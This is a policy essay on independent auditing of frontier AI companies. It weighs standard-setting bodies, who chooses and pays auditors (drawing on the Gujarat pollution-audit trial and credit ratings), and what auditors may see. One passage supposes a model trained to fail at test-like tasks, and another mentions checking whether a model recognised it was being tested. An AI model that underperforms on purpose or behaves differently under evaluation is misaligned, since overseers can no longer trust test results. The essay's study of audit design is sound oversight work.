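Even together, INPO and the NRC could miss a serious fault. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The corrosion had been growing for years while both organizations were inspecting the plant.

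AI companies depend on each other's conduct to some extent, since OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face increased the pressure on all of them. But they also compete with each other, whereas most nuclear operators in the 1980s were local monopolies. An engineer from Ohio could tell a plant in Pennsylvania how to fix a valve without losing a customer. If an Anthropic engineer inspected OpenAI, she might learn things worth billions of dollars to her employer. The leading AI companies' Standards Authority would also have no equivalent of the NRC behind it, and the NRC's backing was what mattered at Peach Bottom.

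### A standard without a settled science

Accountants could at least agree on what a debt was, but Nguyen and colleagues write that there is no settled science of assessing frontier AI models. Models quickly reach the top scores on existing tests, results come without margins of error, and a certificate can be out of date as soon as the developer changes the model.

Three successes in forty attempts is a rough measurement. If Halden 4's true success rate were 15%, twice what the testers saw, a run of forty attempts would still produce four or fewer successes about 26% of the time, and the model would then pass a standard that allows up to a tenth of attempts to succeed. A standard therefore has to specify the number of attempts as well as the number of successes allowed, and the developer's own engineers are often the people who best know how many attempts are realistic.

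The companies could use their knowledge to make the tests easy, or to make them expensive in ways that suit their own equipment. Lawmakers would still have to consult the companies.

### Gadinis's independent board

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, wants someone other than the companies to write the standards, but would keep much of what the companies have written. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026), he argues that their existing policies and procedures already provide much of a regulatory system. The companies publish safety frameworks and descriptions of what each model can't do. Microsoft's internal reviewers of sensitive uses have handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019, and once refused to put live facial recognition on police body cameras. But nobody independent checks that a company followed its own procedure. California has just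 begun to register AI auditors, and Gadinis asks what standards they are supposed to apply.

His answer is a written standard from an independent board, with a profession of auditors to check compliance. His precedent is the body that writes international accounting standards, which tell companies how to prepare their accounts:

1. In 1973 the accounting profession set up a committee in London, which Gadinis describes as a club for its first quarter of a century.
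2. The SEC refused to recognise the club's standards unless it changed.
3. In 2001 the members of a new board became full-time, gave up their ties to firms and took salaries from a foundation they didn't control.
4. In 2009 a group of public regulators gained a veto over who sits on the board, but no other power over it.

More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use these standards. The United States has its own Financial Accounting Standards Board. The SEC oversees that board and recognises its standards as authoritative, according to NTIA's *Financial assurance*.

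Gadinis prefers this to an agency because of the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Since then, he writes, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve has answered to the White House. A president who could fire an AI regulator could also tell that regulator which company's model to block. Regulators with only a veto over appointments would have fewer ways to interfere.

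An independent accounting board can give in to an industry that has political support. In the early 1990s the American board proposed making companies count the stock options they gave employees as an expense, which would have lowered reported profits. Technology companies campaigned against it, and in 1994 the Senate voted 88 to 9 for a resolution urging the board to back down. The board did, and companies didn't have to deduct the cost until after the Enron scandal. In 2008, during the financial crisis, the international board relaxed its rules on valuing assets under pressure from the European Union. A board of AI experts could expect similar pressure the first time its standard delayed an important model.

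The international board also changed because it wanted the SEC's recognition, without which its standards would have been of little use to companies that sold shares in America. No public body currently has that kind of leverage over the Standards Authority. Congress could create it by making the law's audit requirement depend on a standard from an approved board. If Congress did nothing, the three companies could keep control of the Authority.

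Small developers also have reason to worry about standards modelled on what the leading companies do. Gadinis says that the EU's AI Act copied the system the companies had built almost intact, and he regards this as a sign that their system works. Someone worried about barriers to entry would see it as the third step towards a closed market, the point at which the standard comes to resemble what the leaders already do. A requirement for a review committee and a board committee would need little change at Microsoft, which has both, but a newcomer with sixty engineers would have to create them. An independent board could avoid this problem by specifying what a company must prevent and letting the company decide how to organise itself.

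### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark want the government to specify the outcome and private regulators to work out how to achieve it. They proposed the idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), before Clark co-founded Anthropic, and developed it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Hadfield is one of the four experts who advised Governor Newsom on AI auditors in November.

In this scheme, the government sets the required outcome, such as that a model must not enable an untrained person to make a biological weapon. It licenses private regulators that can show they are able to achieve that outcome, and each AI company must hire one and accept its supervision. One regulator might test Halden 5 with human volunteers, while another might study the model's internal calculations. If the second method worked as well for half the price, companies would switch to it, and the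 first regulator would have to improve. Under self-regulation, the industry would also choose the outcome.

The Washington Examiner's *AI governance at a crossroads* describes a related plan by Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, for the federal government to license private governance bodies. Ball doubts that central public regulation can work for a technology with as many uses as electricity. The FRONTIER Act and California's law on verification organisations also license private verifiers and leave them considerable freedom over their methods.

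Halden might choose whichever regulator is easiest to satisfy. Regulators would then compete to be lenient rather than to develop better methods. The government is supposed to prevent this by revoking the licences of regulators that miss the target, but disasters are too rare to show which regulators are missing it.

Suppose a strict regulator and a lenient one each supervise ten companies for five years. Each company has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year under the strict regulator, and a 1% chance under the lenient one. The chance of no catastrophes over the five years is about 95% under the strict regulator and about 60% under the lenient one. So the government would probably see no catastrophes under either regulator and no reason to revoke either licence, although the lenient one allowed ten times as much risk.

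The government would have to check the regulators' work directly. It could plant a known fault in a model to see which regulators find it, or have one regulator repeat another's tests. Frazier, who favours competing evaluation bodies, suggests such cross-checks and a minimum federal standard for all of them. Both would help, but officials would need much of the expertise that the scheme was supposed to make unnecessary. Hadfield and Clark concede that regulatory markets won't work in all circumstances. These markets would work better for harms that happen often enough to measure, such as fraud, than for the rare catastrophes that prompt most of the demand for frontier audits.

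### A public agency

An agency could write the standard itself, as the Federal Aviation Administration does for aircraft. Amodei's November principles partly take this approach, with government-approved tests and audits that could block an unsafe model, according to Gupta in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*. Public officials don't depend on the companies' fees, they can impose penalties without the constitutional difficulty FINRA faced, and courts can review their actions.

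The standards do depend on the President, whose administration chooses the director of CAISI, the government's testing centre. Kahn reports that the administration replaced its original choice, Colin Burns, because he had once worked for Anthropic. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months. Burns's case illustrates the problem of expertise. If the government rejects everyone who has worked for a frontier company, it loses many of the people who know how to test a frontier model, but if it hires them, it can be accused of regulatory capture.

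A private body can pay its staff more than a government agency can. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* argues that a FINRA-style body could use members' fees to pay for evaluators and testing equipment, without waiting for Congress to approve a budget each year. This is an advantage, but a publicly controlled body can also have it if it charges compulsory fees, as the PCAOB does.

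Such an agency is also unlikely soon. In July Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser, said "There will not be an FDA for AI", according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won’t Create ‘FDA for AI’*. By late September the three companies had approached him about running their Standards Authority, Prothom Alo reports. They had also approached Arati Prabhakar, a former director of the White House science office, so they weren't looking only for opponents of regulation. But officials who expect such offers have a reason to stay on good terms with the industry.

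### How each design changes the risk of capture

The table compares each design with a voluntary body that the leading companies run. Such a body can't easily shut anyone out, but it can write standards that its founders already meet.

| Design | Who can overrule the standard? | Capture risk it lowers | Capture risk it raises |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA-style body | A federal supervisor, which can rewrite the rules | Weak checks, if the supervisor uses its power | Shutting out rivals, because membership becomes a condition of doing business and the incumbents pay for the gatekeeper |
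| Peer inspection, as at INPO | Nobody, although a regulator can impose stricter rules of its own | Weak checks, if one company's accident hurts the others and a regulator can close a plant or a lab | Shutting out rivals, if inspectors learn a newcomer's secrets |
| Independent board, as Gadinis proposes | Regulators can veto members, and a legislature can threaten the board | Weak checks, because the companies don't employ the people who write the standard | Shutting out rivals, if the standard copies the internal bureaucracy of large companies |
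| Regulatory market | The government, by changing the outcome or withdrawing a licence | Shutting out rivals, because a newcomer can choose a method it can afford | Weak checks, because private regulators can win clients by being lenient |
| Public agency | Courts, Congress and the President | Weak checks, while the agency has experts and political support | Shutting out rivals, because large companies cope better with a slow approval process, and politicians can favour their friends |

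Most designs that reduce the risk of weak checks also raise the risk of a closed market, because a body strong enough to refuse Anthropic can also refuse its rivals. The PCAOB comes closest to avoiding this trade-off. It has public appointees, an SEC veto over its rules, and compulsory fees that rise with company size. But the cost of the audits themselves still fell hardest on small companies.

### Splitting the job

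The standards don't have to be written by a single body. Nguyen and colleagues propose that the people who define what "safe" and "tested" mean take no money from the AI industry. Companies would instead pay for shared testing equipment, and institutions with a record of serving the public would carry out the evaluations. Companies would still contribute engineers and expertise, but they couldn't threaten the standard writers' budget. Governments or charities would have to fund that budget, and they could also withdraw the money.

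Frazier would divide the work by subject. Private bodies would write and run the tests, overseen by the federal cybersecurity agency for cyberattacks and by the health department for biological weapons. CAISI would define which models count as frontier models and set a minimum for all the tests. The government would still decide whether to punish a company or block a model. No single private body could then control the whole market, and each would answer to officials who know its subject. But a general model like Halden 5 would need to satisfy several bodies, which would cost a newcomer more than satisfying one. There is also no obvious existing department to oversee tests for loss of control over a model.

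Since the science is immature, Nguyen and colleagues would have the early standards certify a company's processes and its continuous monitoring of models, rather than a score on a particular day. This avoids overstating the reliability of a single test result. It also favours companies with well-documented processes, but a company can have extensive documentation and still commit fraud, as Enron did. A process standard therefore needs at least some tests that the company can't prepare for, such as an auditor trying to copy the model's weights without warning.

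The companies will probably finish their own standards before any of these bodies exists. Under the timetable they agreed with the White House, minimum internal standards for their controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring their auditors. The first auditors under the accord will therefore start work before the standards they audit against are set, and the companies that hired them will have a large part in setting those standards.

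## Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor who finds a fault has to decide whether to report it. Under the client-pays model, where the audited company chooses and pays its own auditor, an honest report may cost the auditor a client. A dishonest one may cost more, but only if somebody finds out. An auditor who cared only about money would tell the truth when

p × L > B

Here p is the chance that somebody exposes a false report, L is what the auditor would then lose in fines, clients or its licence, and B is the profit it would lose by giving the company an unfavourable report.

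Suppose Halden pays its auditor $10 million a year, $2 million of it profit, and the auditor expects to keep the contract for another five years if Halden is happy. Losing the contract over an unfavorable report would cost the auditor $10 million in profit. If a false clean report has a 5% chance of exposure, and exposure would cost the auditor $50 million, the expected penalty is only $2.5 million, so the auditor profits more by lying. To make honesty more profitable, the government would have to raise the chance of exposure above 20% or the penalty above $200 million. A small non-profit auditor could not pay such a penalty.

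Suppose instead that a public body draws Halden's auditor at random and pays the same $10 million from a central fund, whatever the report says. Halden can no longer take the contract away. The auditor may still hope for consulting work or a job at Halden, so assume B is $1 million. The expected penalty of $2.5 million now exceeds B, which is enough to keep the auditor honest.

But a guaranteed fee creates a different temptation, to skip the work. If the auditor could save $6 million by writing a clean report without running most of the tests, a false report would gain it $7 million in total, against an expected penalty of only $2.5 million. The public body could respond by repeating a fifth of all audits. If it caught every false report in those it repeated, the expected penalty would rise to at least $10 million, and honest work would again be more profitable than a false report.

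The inequality leaves out conscience, and many auditors would report a danger even at a loss to themselves. It also leaves out self-deception. An auditor who wants to keep a client may sincerely interpret ambiguous evidence in the client's favour.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best test of these changes comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator to reform pollution audits of factories (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). 3ie, a research funder that supported the study, calls it the first randomised trial of an environmental regulation.

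Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants that could pollute heavily to hire an auditor every year. The auditor measured pollution on three visits and reported to the plant and the regulator. In theory, auditors had good reason to be honest. The regulator recertified them every two years and could decertify any that filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

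Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. Plants in the study that hired their own auditors reported paying about 24,000 rupees (nearly $500) on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. So many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements they reported.

The study covered all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that were eligible for these audits. For two years, 240 plants stayed under the old system, while 233 had a new one with four changes:

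1. The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

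Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked some plants under the old system without warning the auditors. For one pollutant, fine particles from boilers, the auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit, but the colleges found that 59% were over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges'. Auditors who invented readings seem to have preferred ones that passed without looking too good.

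Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants the researchers had assigned them to, so better auditors can't explain the improvement.

The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new system, or about a fifth of the typical spread between readings. Most of the fall was in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts.

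Those plants were the most likely to be penalized if an auditor reported accurately. When a reading was more than ten times the limit, the regulator sent a closure notice or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70% of cases. For readings up to one and a half times the limit, it did so in under 10%. The researchers estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive.

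### How far the result applies to AI

The experiment can't show which of the four changes caused the results, because every plant under the new system got all four. But reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, just as the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. Duflo and colleagues argue that a central pool would do little by itself, because plants could still shop for a favourable auditor. That prediction is sensible, but the trial didn't test it.

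A two-year trial also does not show whether a reform will last. The colleges that repeated the readings might eventually have begun to collude with the auditors. Accurate audits are no help if the worst offenders file no reports, and about three in ten plants filed none in a given year under either system, some because they had closed or disputed that the rule applied to them.

The biggest difference from AI auditing is that the auditors were measuring something simple. A second team could go to the same chimney ten days later with the same kind of instrument and get a comparable number. If one team tests whether Halden 4 can break into a network and sees three successes in forty attempts, a second team might see five, and both could be reporting accurately. No instrument can measure whether Halden's managers take warnings seriously. A bonus for agreeing with a second auditor might even lead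 auditors to guess what the second one will say.

Some parts of an AI audit are easier to repeat than others. A second auditor can check whether one employee acting alone can still copy the model's weights, whether the tested version is the one on sale, and whether a test described in the report took place. Repeat checks would catch an auditor who skipped the work, which was a large part of the problem in Gujarat, but they would be much less useful against one who did the work and drew a generous conclusion.

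The old system in Gujarat also gives reason to doubt rotation, which forces companies to change auditors every few years. It limited each audit firm to three years at a plant, but auditors still filed false reports. A firm known for leniency could lose one client to rotation and use that reputation to win another. Three former chairmen of the SEC supported compulsory rotation for financial auditors in 2002, but Congress didn't adopt it.

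### What happened when bond issuers began to pay

A credit rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Standard & Poor's (S&P) used to charge the investors who read its ratings. In 1974 it began charging the companies that issued the bonds instead, as its rival Moody's had done in 1970 (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011, *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*).

Moody's began charging issuers before S&P did. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared S&P's ratings with Moody's ratings of the same bonds. While S&P still charged investors, it gave lower ratings than Moody's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

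S&P raised its ratings only for bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality. The inequality predicts this, because the agency had the most to lose by disappointing issuers when fees were high, and issuers had the most to gain from a higher rating when credit quality was low. Duflo and colleagues cite a separate comparison of two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

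A higher rating may still be accurate. A company that pays for its rating may give the agency more private information, and later research found that issuer-paid agencies became relatively better at predicting defaults after the change. The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, argues that payment by issuers gives the market a stronger and less biased signal than payment by investors or government sponsorship. It points out that even in the mortgage markets that collapsed in 2008, lower-rated securities defaulted more often. But an agency can rank securities correctly and still grade them all too generously. Likewise, an AI auditor might correctly judge Halden safer than a rival but wrongly pass both.

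Anyone who replaces the AI company in paying the auditor will also have preferences that could bias the audit, just as investors who pay for credit ratings can bias them. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes an experiment in which people rating companies leaned towards ratings that suited their clients' investments. This bias was weaker when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could presumably recognise a poor rating.

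*Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies*, a theoretical paper, argues that regulators' reliance on ratings probably distorted the ratings more than the source of payment did. When a bank must hold highly rated securities, a high rating is valuable to the bank even if nobody believes it. A compulsory AI audit could have the same effect, because a developer that needs a certificate to sell its model will want one whether or not it learned anything from the audit. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment serves only to meet a legal requirement.

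After the financial crisis, Congress considered no longer letting issuers choose their own rating agencies. In 2010 it asked the SEC to study a system in which an independent body would assign agencies to rate new securities made from bundles of loans. The SEC never adopted such a system. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no market in which the audited party didn't hire its own auditor. Random assignment of auditors has strong support from one experiment but almost no history in large markets.

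### Who pays AI evaluators now

Philanthropy and payments from frontier companies fund most organisations that assess AI, according to Brundage and colleagues. The mix varies widely.

METR, the non-profit that helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, relies on donations. It says it can't accept money given by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. In August 2026, METR announced that it had received about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months. Its contributions in 2024 totaled $13.6 million, according to CNBC (2026), which also reports that OpenAI did not pay METR for reviewing the attack.

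It is less clear who pays for the work of Transluce and Apollo Research, which specialises in detecting deceptive models. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with both, along with METR and Goodfire, which studies models' internal calculations. Zvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months. Even if a donor covered all their salaries, OpenAI would still have chosen Apollo, and could choose someone else for the next assessment.

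Commercial evaluators depend more directly on customers or investors. Vals AI, which tests models on industry-specific tasks, announced a $40 million funding round in August and grew from eight employees to about 30 during the year. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture for embedded evaluators from Faculty, Accenture's AI business. According to CNBC, Anthropic says it is paying for them because the work is urgent, and that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

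Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, goes further. It says that frontier companies shouldn't own or govern the evaluators or do other significant business with them, and that no payment should depend on the findings.

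A large consultancy could find the rule against other business hard to meet, because AI companies and their customers are natural clients for its other services. But an evaluator could meet all three conditions and still depend on fixed fees from the company it checks. A ban on payment by results protects the evaluator's current fee but doesn't stop the company from hiring someone else next time. Credit rating agencies accepted a similar rule in 2008, when New York's attorney general got them to charge for their work upfront, but an issuer that received a poor rating could still go elsewhere for the next one.

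An evaluator that turns down the company's money can still depend on the company for access. Developers take part in most evaluations voluntarily, and Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may soften their conclusions to keep access to future models. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators had said to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." In the inequality, B includes the value of next year's access. That value is considerable for METR, because its donors are partly paying for what it can learn inside the companies.

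### The charge that donors bring their own bias

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use money and careers to do as much good as possible, and many of its donors think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that many of the organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum were built with the movement's money, and that the same people hold roles in several of them. For example, Rajiv Dattani sits on METR's board and was a founding adviser to Transluce. The head of another evaluator, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics.

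Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. The article quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR as a whole would probably have to withdraw if its staff had to be as independent of Anthropic as the law requires financial auditors to be of their clients. For example, an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest.

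Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR replied that he joined after the investigation had ended. Even so, a formal audit regime would require investigators to disclose this kind of connection, and probably to avoid it.

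Donors and companies might bias an evaluator in different directions. A donor who believes AI could kill everyone may lose interest in an evaluator that never finds anything alarming, so the evaluator has a reason to exaggerate danger. A company with friends at the evaluator may get a gentler report. Both could happen at once. Someone who suspects regulatory capture would expect the evaluator to exaggerate the danger of AI in general, which makes strict rules more likely, and to go easy on Anthropic in particular.

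To find out whether such ties have biased METR's work, someone would need to compare its findings with those of an evaluator with different donors and friends. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks each frontier company to admit several organisations and let them publish where they disagree, which would make that comparison easier. If an evaluator funded by worried donors and another funded by taxes both found the same fault in Halden 5, the source of the money would matter much less. If they disagreed, readers would at least know which conclusion to examine more closely.

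Curi reports that some people in the White House and at AI companies consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading labs. If the government refused to recognise METR for this reason, the companies would have to use other auditors, possibly including consultancies with more commercial ties to them than METR has.

### The clearinghouse plan

The Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, makes the most direct attempt to bring the Gujarat reforms to AI in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). It wants Congress to set up a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect a fee from the industry and assign an auditor to each audit.

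The federation thinks two Supreme Court decisions make it harder for an agency to act as a neutral technical judge. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Court stopped requiring judges to defer to agencies' readings of unclear laws, and in *Trump v. Slaughter* it put nearly all agencies under the president's control. This is partly why the federation would leave the audits to private firms under government oversight. A president could still put pressure on the clearinghouse, but a random draw would leave less room for favouritism than a decision about which model to approve.

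A weakness of the plan is that companies can choose whether to pay the fee. Suppose Halden opts in and the clearinghouse assigns it a strict auditor. Halden can't fire the auditor, but if it can leave the scheme next year and stop paying, it can put similar pressure on the clearinghouse by threatening to leave. A company that expects to fail its audit may never join.

Congress could fix this by making the fee compulsory. Otherwise it would need to offer companies something valuable for joining. One option is a proposal by Brundage and colleagues that governments require frontier audits when they buy AI systems, with stricter requirements for uses such as health and defence. A company that wanted those contracts would then have a reason to stay in the scheme even after a bad report.

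### Other ways to pay, and which audits to keep public

Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any one way of paying auditors, because they think there is too little evidence to choose one. Their other safeguards would apply however auditors are paid. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships, and people moving between AI companies and audit firms would have to wait before starting the new job. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a company to shop around for a favorable auditor. A body like the accounting oversight board would check the auditors.

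They think payment by regulators or insurers deserves particular attention among the alternatives to payment by the audited company. An insurer that would have to cover damage caused by Halden 5 has a reason to want an accurate audit, but its losses are capped at the policy limit. If the policy covers up to $500 million, the insurer loses the same amount from a $500 million accident as from a $1 trillion catastrophe, so it has little reason to pay for tests that only help prevent the catastrophe. Insurance would therefore suit frequent, moderate harms better than the disasters that frontier audits are mainly meant to prevent.

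In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) ask which parts of an audit the state should do itself. They studied nine audit regimes, including those for aircraft, medical software, company accounts and cybersecurity at nuclear plants. For each, they looked at who develops the audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it.

Public bodies did more of the work where a failure could badly hurt outsiders, the risks were uncertain, checking was expensive, the information was sensitive, or a few firms dominated the industry. In aviation, public bodies take a large part in all three steps. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body only judges the auditors.

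Frontier AI looks more like aviation on most of these measures. Stein and colleagues therefore want public bodies to be directly involved in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that examine a model's internal workings. Private auditors under public oversight could check a company's governance and security, and test models from the outside. At Halden, a government team would study the internals of Halden 5 for signs of deception, while a private firm would find out who can copy its weights. Public money and industry fees would both help pay for the work.

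The nine cases show what governments have chosen to do, but Stein and colleagues say they didn't measure how effective the audits were. They assumed that a regime works best when its auditors suit the risks of the industry. They also suggest that a large jurisdiction such as the United States might need hundreds of public employees to carry out their plan. At the start of 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI.

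### Taxes, levies, donations and fees

Four sources of money are realistic in the near term. The table assumes that the levy is compulsory and that companies paying fees directly also choose their auditors.

| Source | Independence from the audited company | Scale | Political exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes | High, although the company can lobby whoever sets the budget | Potentially large: the UK AI Security Institute receives £66 million a year | High, because a legislature can cut the budget and a government can replace the leadership |
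| Industry levy | High, if a public body also assigns the auditor | Grows with the industry | Medium, because it needs a law, but not a fresh vote on the budget every year if the law is well drafted |
| Philanthropy | Medium, because the company still controls access | Can grow fast, as METR's did, but can also disappear | Low for the money, though officials may refuse to recognise evaluators whose donors they distrust |
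| Client fees | Low | Grows with demand for audits | Low |

A levy proportional to revenue would also help with the complaint that audits shut out small competitors. At 0.1% of revenue, a market leader with $50 billion would pay $50 million a year, and Halden, with $300 million, would pay $300,000. If each company's audit cost $10 million, the leader's surplus could cover the rest of Halden's audit and leave about $30 million for repeat checks and audits of other small developers. The leader might fairly complain that it was paying to inspect its rivals, but it would also find it harder to use the cost of audits against them.

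Taxes could have the same effect without singling out the industry, though at the public's expense. They would work best for the public testing that Stein and colleagues recommend, and for audits of open-weight developers that have no revenue to levy. Donations can pay for new methods now, before any law exists, but they are a poor basis for a permanent legal requirement because no legislature can oblige a donor to keep giving.

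Who chooses the auditor probably matters more than who pays. If a public body assigned Halden's auditor and set the fee, Halden could pay the bill directly without gaining much influence. But if Halden could pick its auditor, auditors would still compete to please companies like Halden, even if a central fund paid them. Legislators who can't get support for a new fund could therefore start by having a public body assign auditors.

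Current American plans mostly work on the other side of the inequality. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier that approved an unsafe model could lose its licence, which increases L, but the bill also reduces L by shielding verifiers from most lawsuits. B barely changes, because the developer still chooses among the licensed verifiers. Fathom helped draft the bill, and its head, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators who depend on the labs for revenue could "start rubber-stamping stuff". Oversight helps, but officials would have to catch lenient verifiers often enough that the expected loss outweighs the value of keeping a client. The assignment scheme that California's experts asked the state to consider would reduce that value directly.

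Random assignment is difficult when there are few auditors. Gujarat's trial involved 42 audit firms in its first year, all trained to take the same measurements. AI evaluators are fewer and specialise in different risks. If only one organisation can properly assess whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, it will get the job no matter who chooses.

A public body could still assign evaluators to companies, and let a company reject one only if it showed a conflict of interest. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. A fixed term of perhaps three years would give a frontier AI company's auditor that time, and the company would have no say in where the auditor went next.

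## What the auditor may see and publish

An auditor can miss a danger if Halden controls what she sees, even if the state assigns her and a central fund pays her. If Halden also controls what she publishes, the public may never hear about the dangers she finds.

### Four levels of access

Suppose the auditor wants to know whether Halden 4 can break into a company's network. She uses an ordinary customer account to ask the public model forty times to attack a mock network, and it refuses every time. She learns that the safeguards held in those tests, but not what the model could do if somebody got around them. Customers are already using the model by this point.

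Access to the unreleased model lets the auditor test it before customers get it and with the safeguards switched off. The model breaks in on three of forty attempts. If Halden lets her read the model's raw reasoning, she can also look for signs that it recognised it was being tested.

Next, Halden gives her access to its training process and internal records. She learns that a version from two months earlier broke in nine times out of forty, and that engineers then trained the model to fail at tasks very like the test. The fall from nine to three could mean that the model became safer, or only that it learned to do badly on this kind of task. She could hardly have discovered this ambiguity by testing only the finished model.

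Finally, the auditor gets a desk in the company's office. Over lunch, an engineer mentions that nobody tested several copies of the model working together because the release date was too close. She wouldn't have learned this from the files, because a test that nobody ran leaves no record.

An auditor with enough access can also check a company's reasoning and find weak arguments that a test of the model wouldn't expose. METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on AI's contribution to AI research, and judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey about use of the model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and pointed to its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

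Access is of little use without time to read the material. When METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, investigated the break-in at Hugging Face, they had so many records to read in their six days at OpenAI that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, as saying the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The researchers also had to discover the gaps in the data themselves. A more complete set of transcripts arrived only on their third and last visit, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

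### Knowledge and sympathy in bank supervision

An auditor who stays for months learns more, but she also gets to know and perhaps like the people she is checking. Bank supervision, the precedent Amodei cites, has had both effects. Federal regulators station examiners at the largest American banks, where they read internal reports, question managers and follow the banks' risks from week to week. Anthropic uses the same comparison, though Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* notes that the company admits it is imperfect.

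Bank examiners are an imperfect precedent for evaluators embedded at AI companies. Examiners work for the state and can demand almost any record, but they publish very little about an individual bank, and even the rating they give it is confidential. An embedded evaluator is there with the company's permission and sees what it allows, and her main power is to publish. The banking precedent therefore supports close access much better than it supports public reporting.

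There is some evidence that supervision is more effective when the supervisor is physically close. *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* (Gopalan, Kalda and Manela, 2021) studied banks whose federal regulator had closed a nearby field office. After the closures, those banks paid out more cash, relied more on borrowed money and became more likely to fail than similar banks in the same area.

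Some of the evidence of sympathy comes from the regulators themselves. In 2009 William Dudley, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to examine how its supervisors had performed before the financial crisis. Beim's *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009) described employees who were afraid to contradict their bosses and whose warnings were watered down to reach consensus. It also described examiners who deferred to the banks, partly because they thought they needed the bankers' goodwill to get information. One employee told Beim's team that within three weeks of starting the job, he had seen the capture set in.

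Those examiners had legal authority and still felt they needed goodwill. An AI evaluator whose access depends on a contract needs it more. Beim relied on interviews, though, so his report is better evidence of how the staff felt than of how many bad decisions they made.

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) measures bank supervisors' leniency by comparing state and federal ratings of the same banks. State and federal supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered banks on a schedule fixed in advance, and both rate them on the same scale from 1 (soundest) to 5 (weakest). Since neither supervisor chooses when its turn comes, a consistent difference between their ratings probably comes from the examiners.

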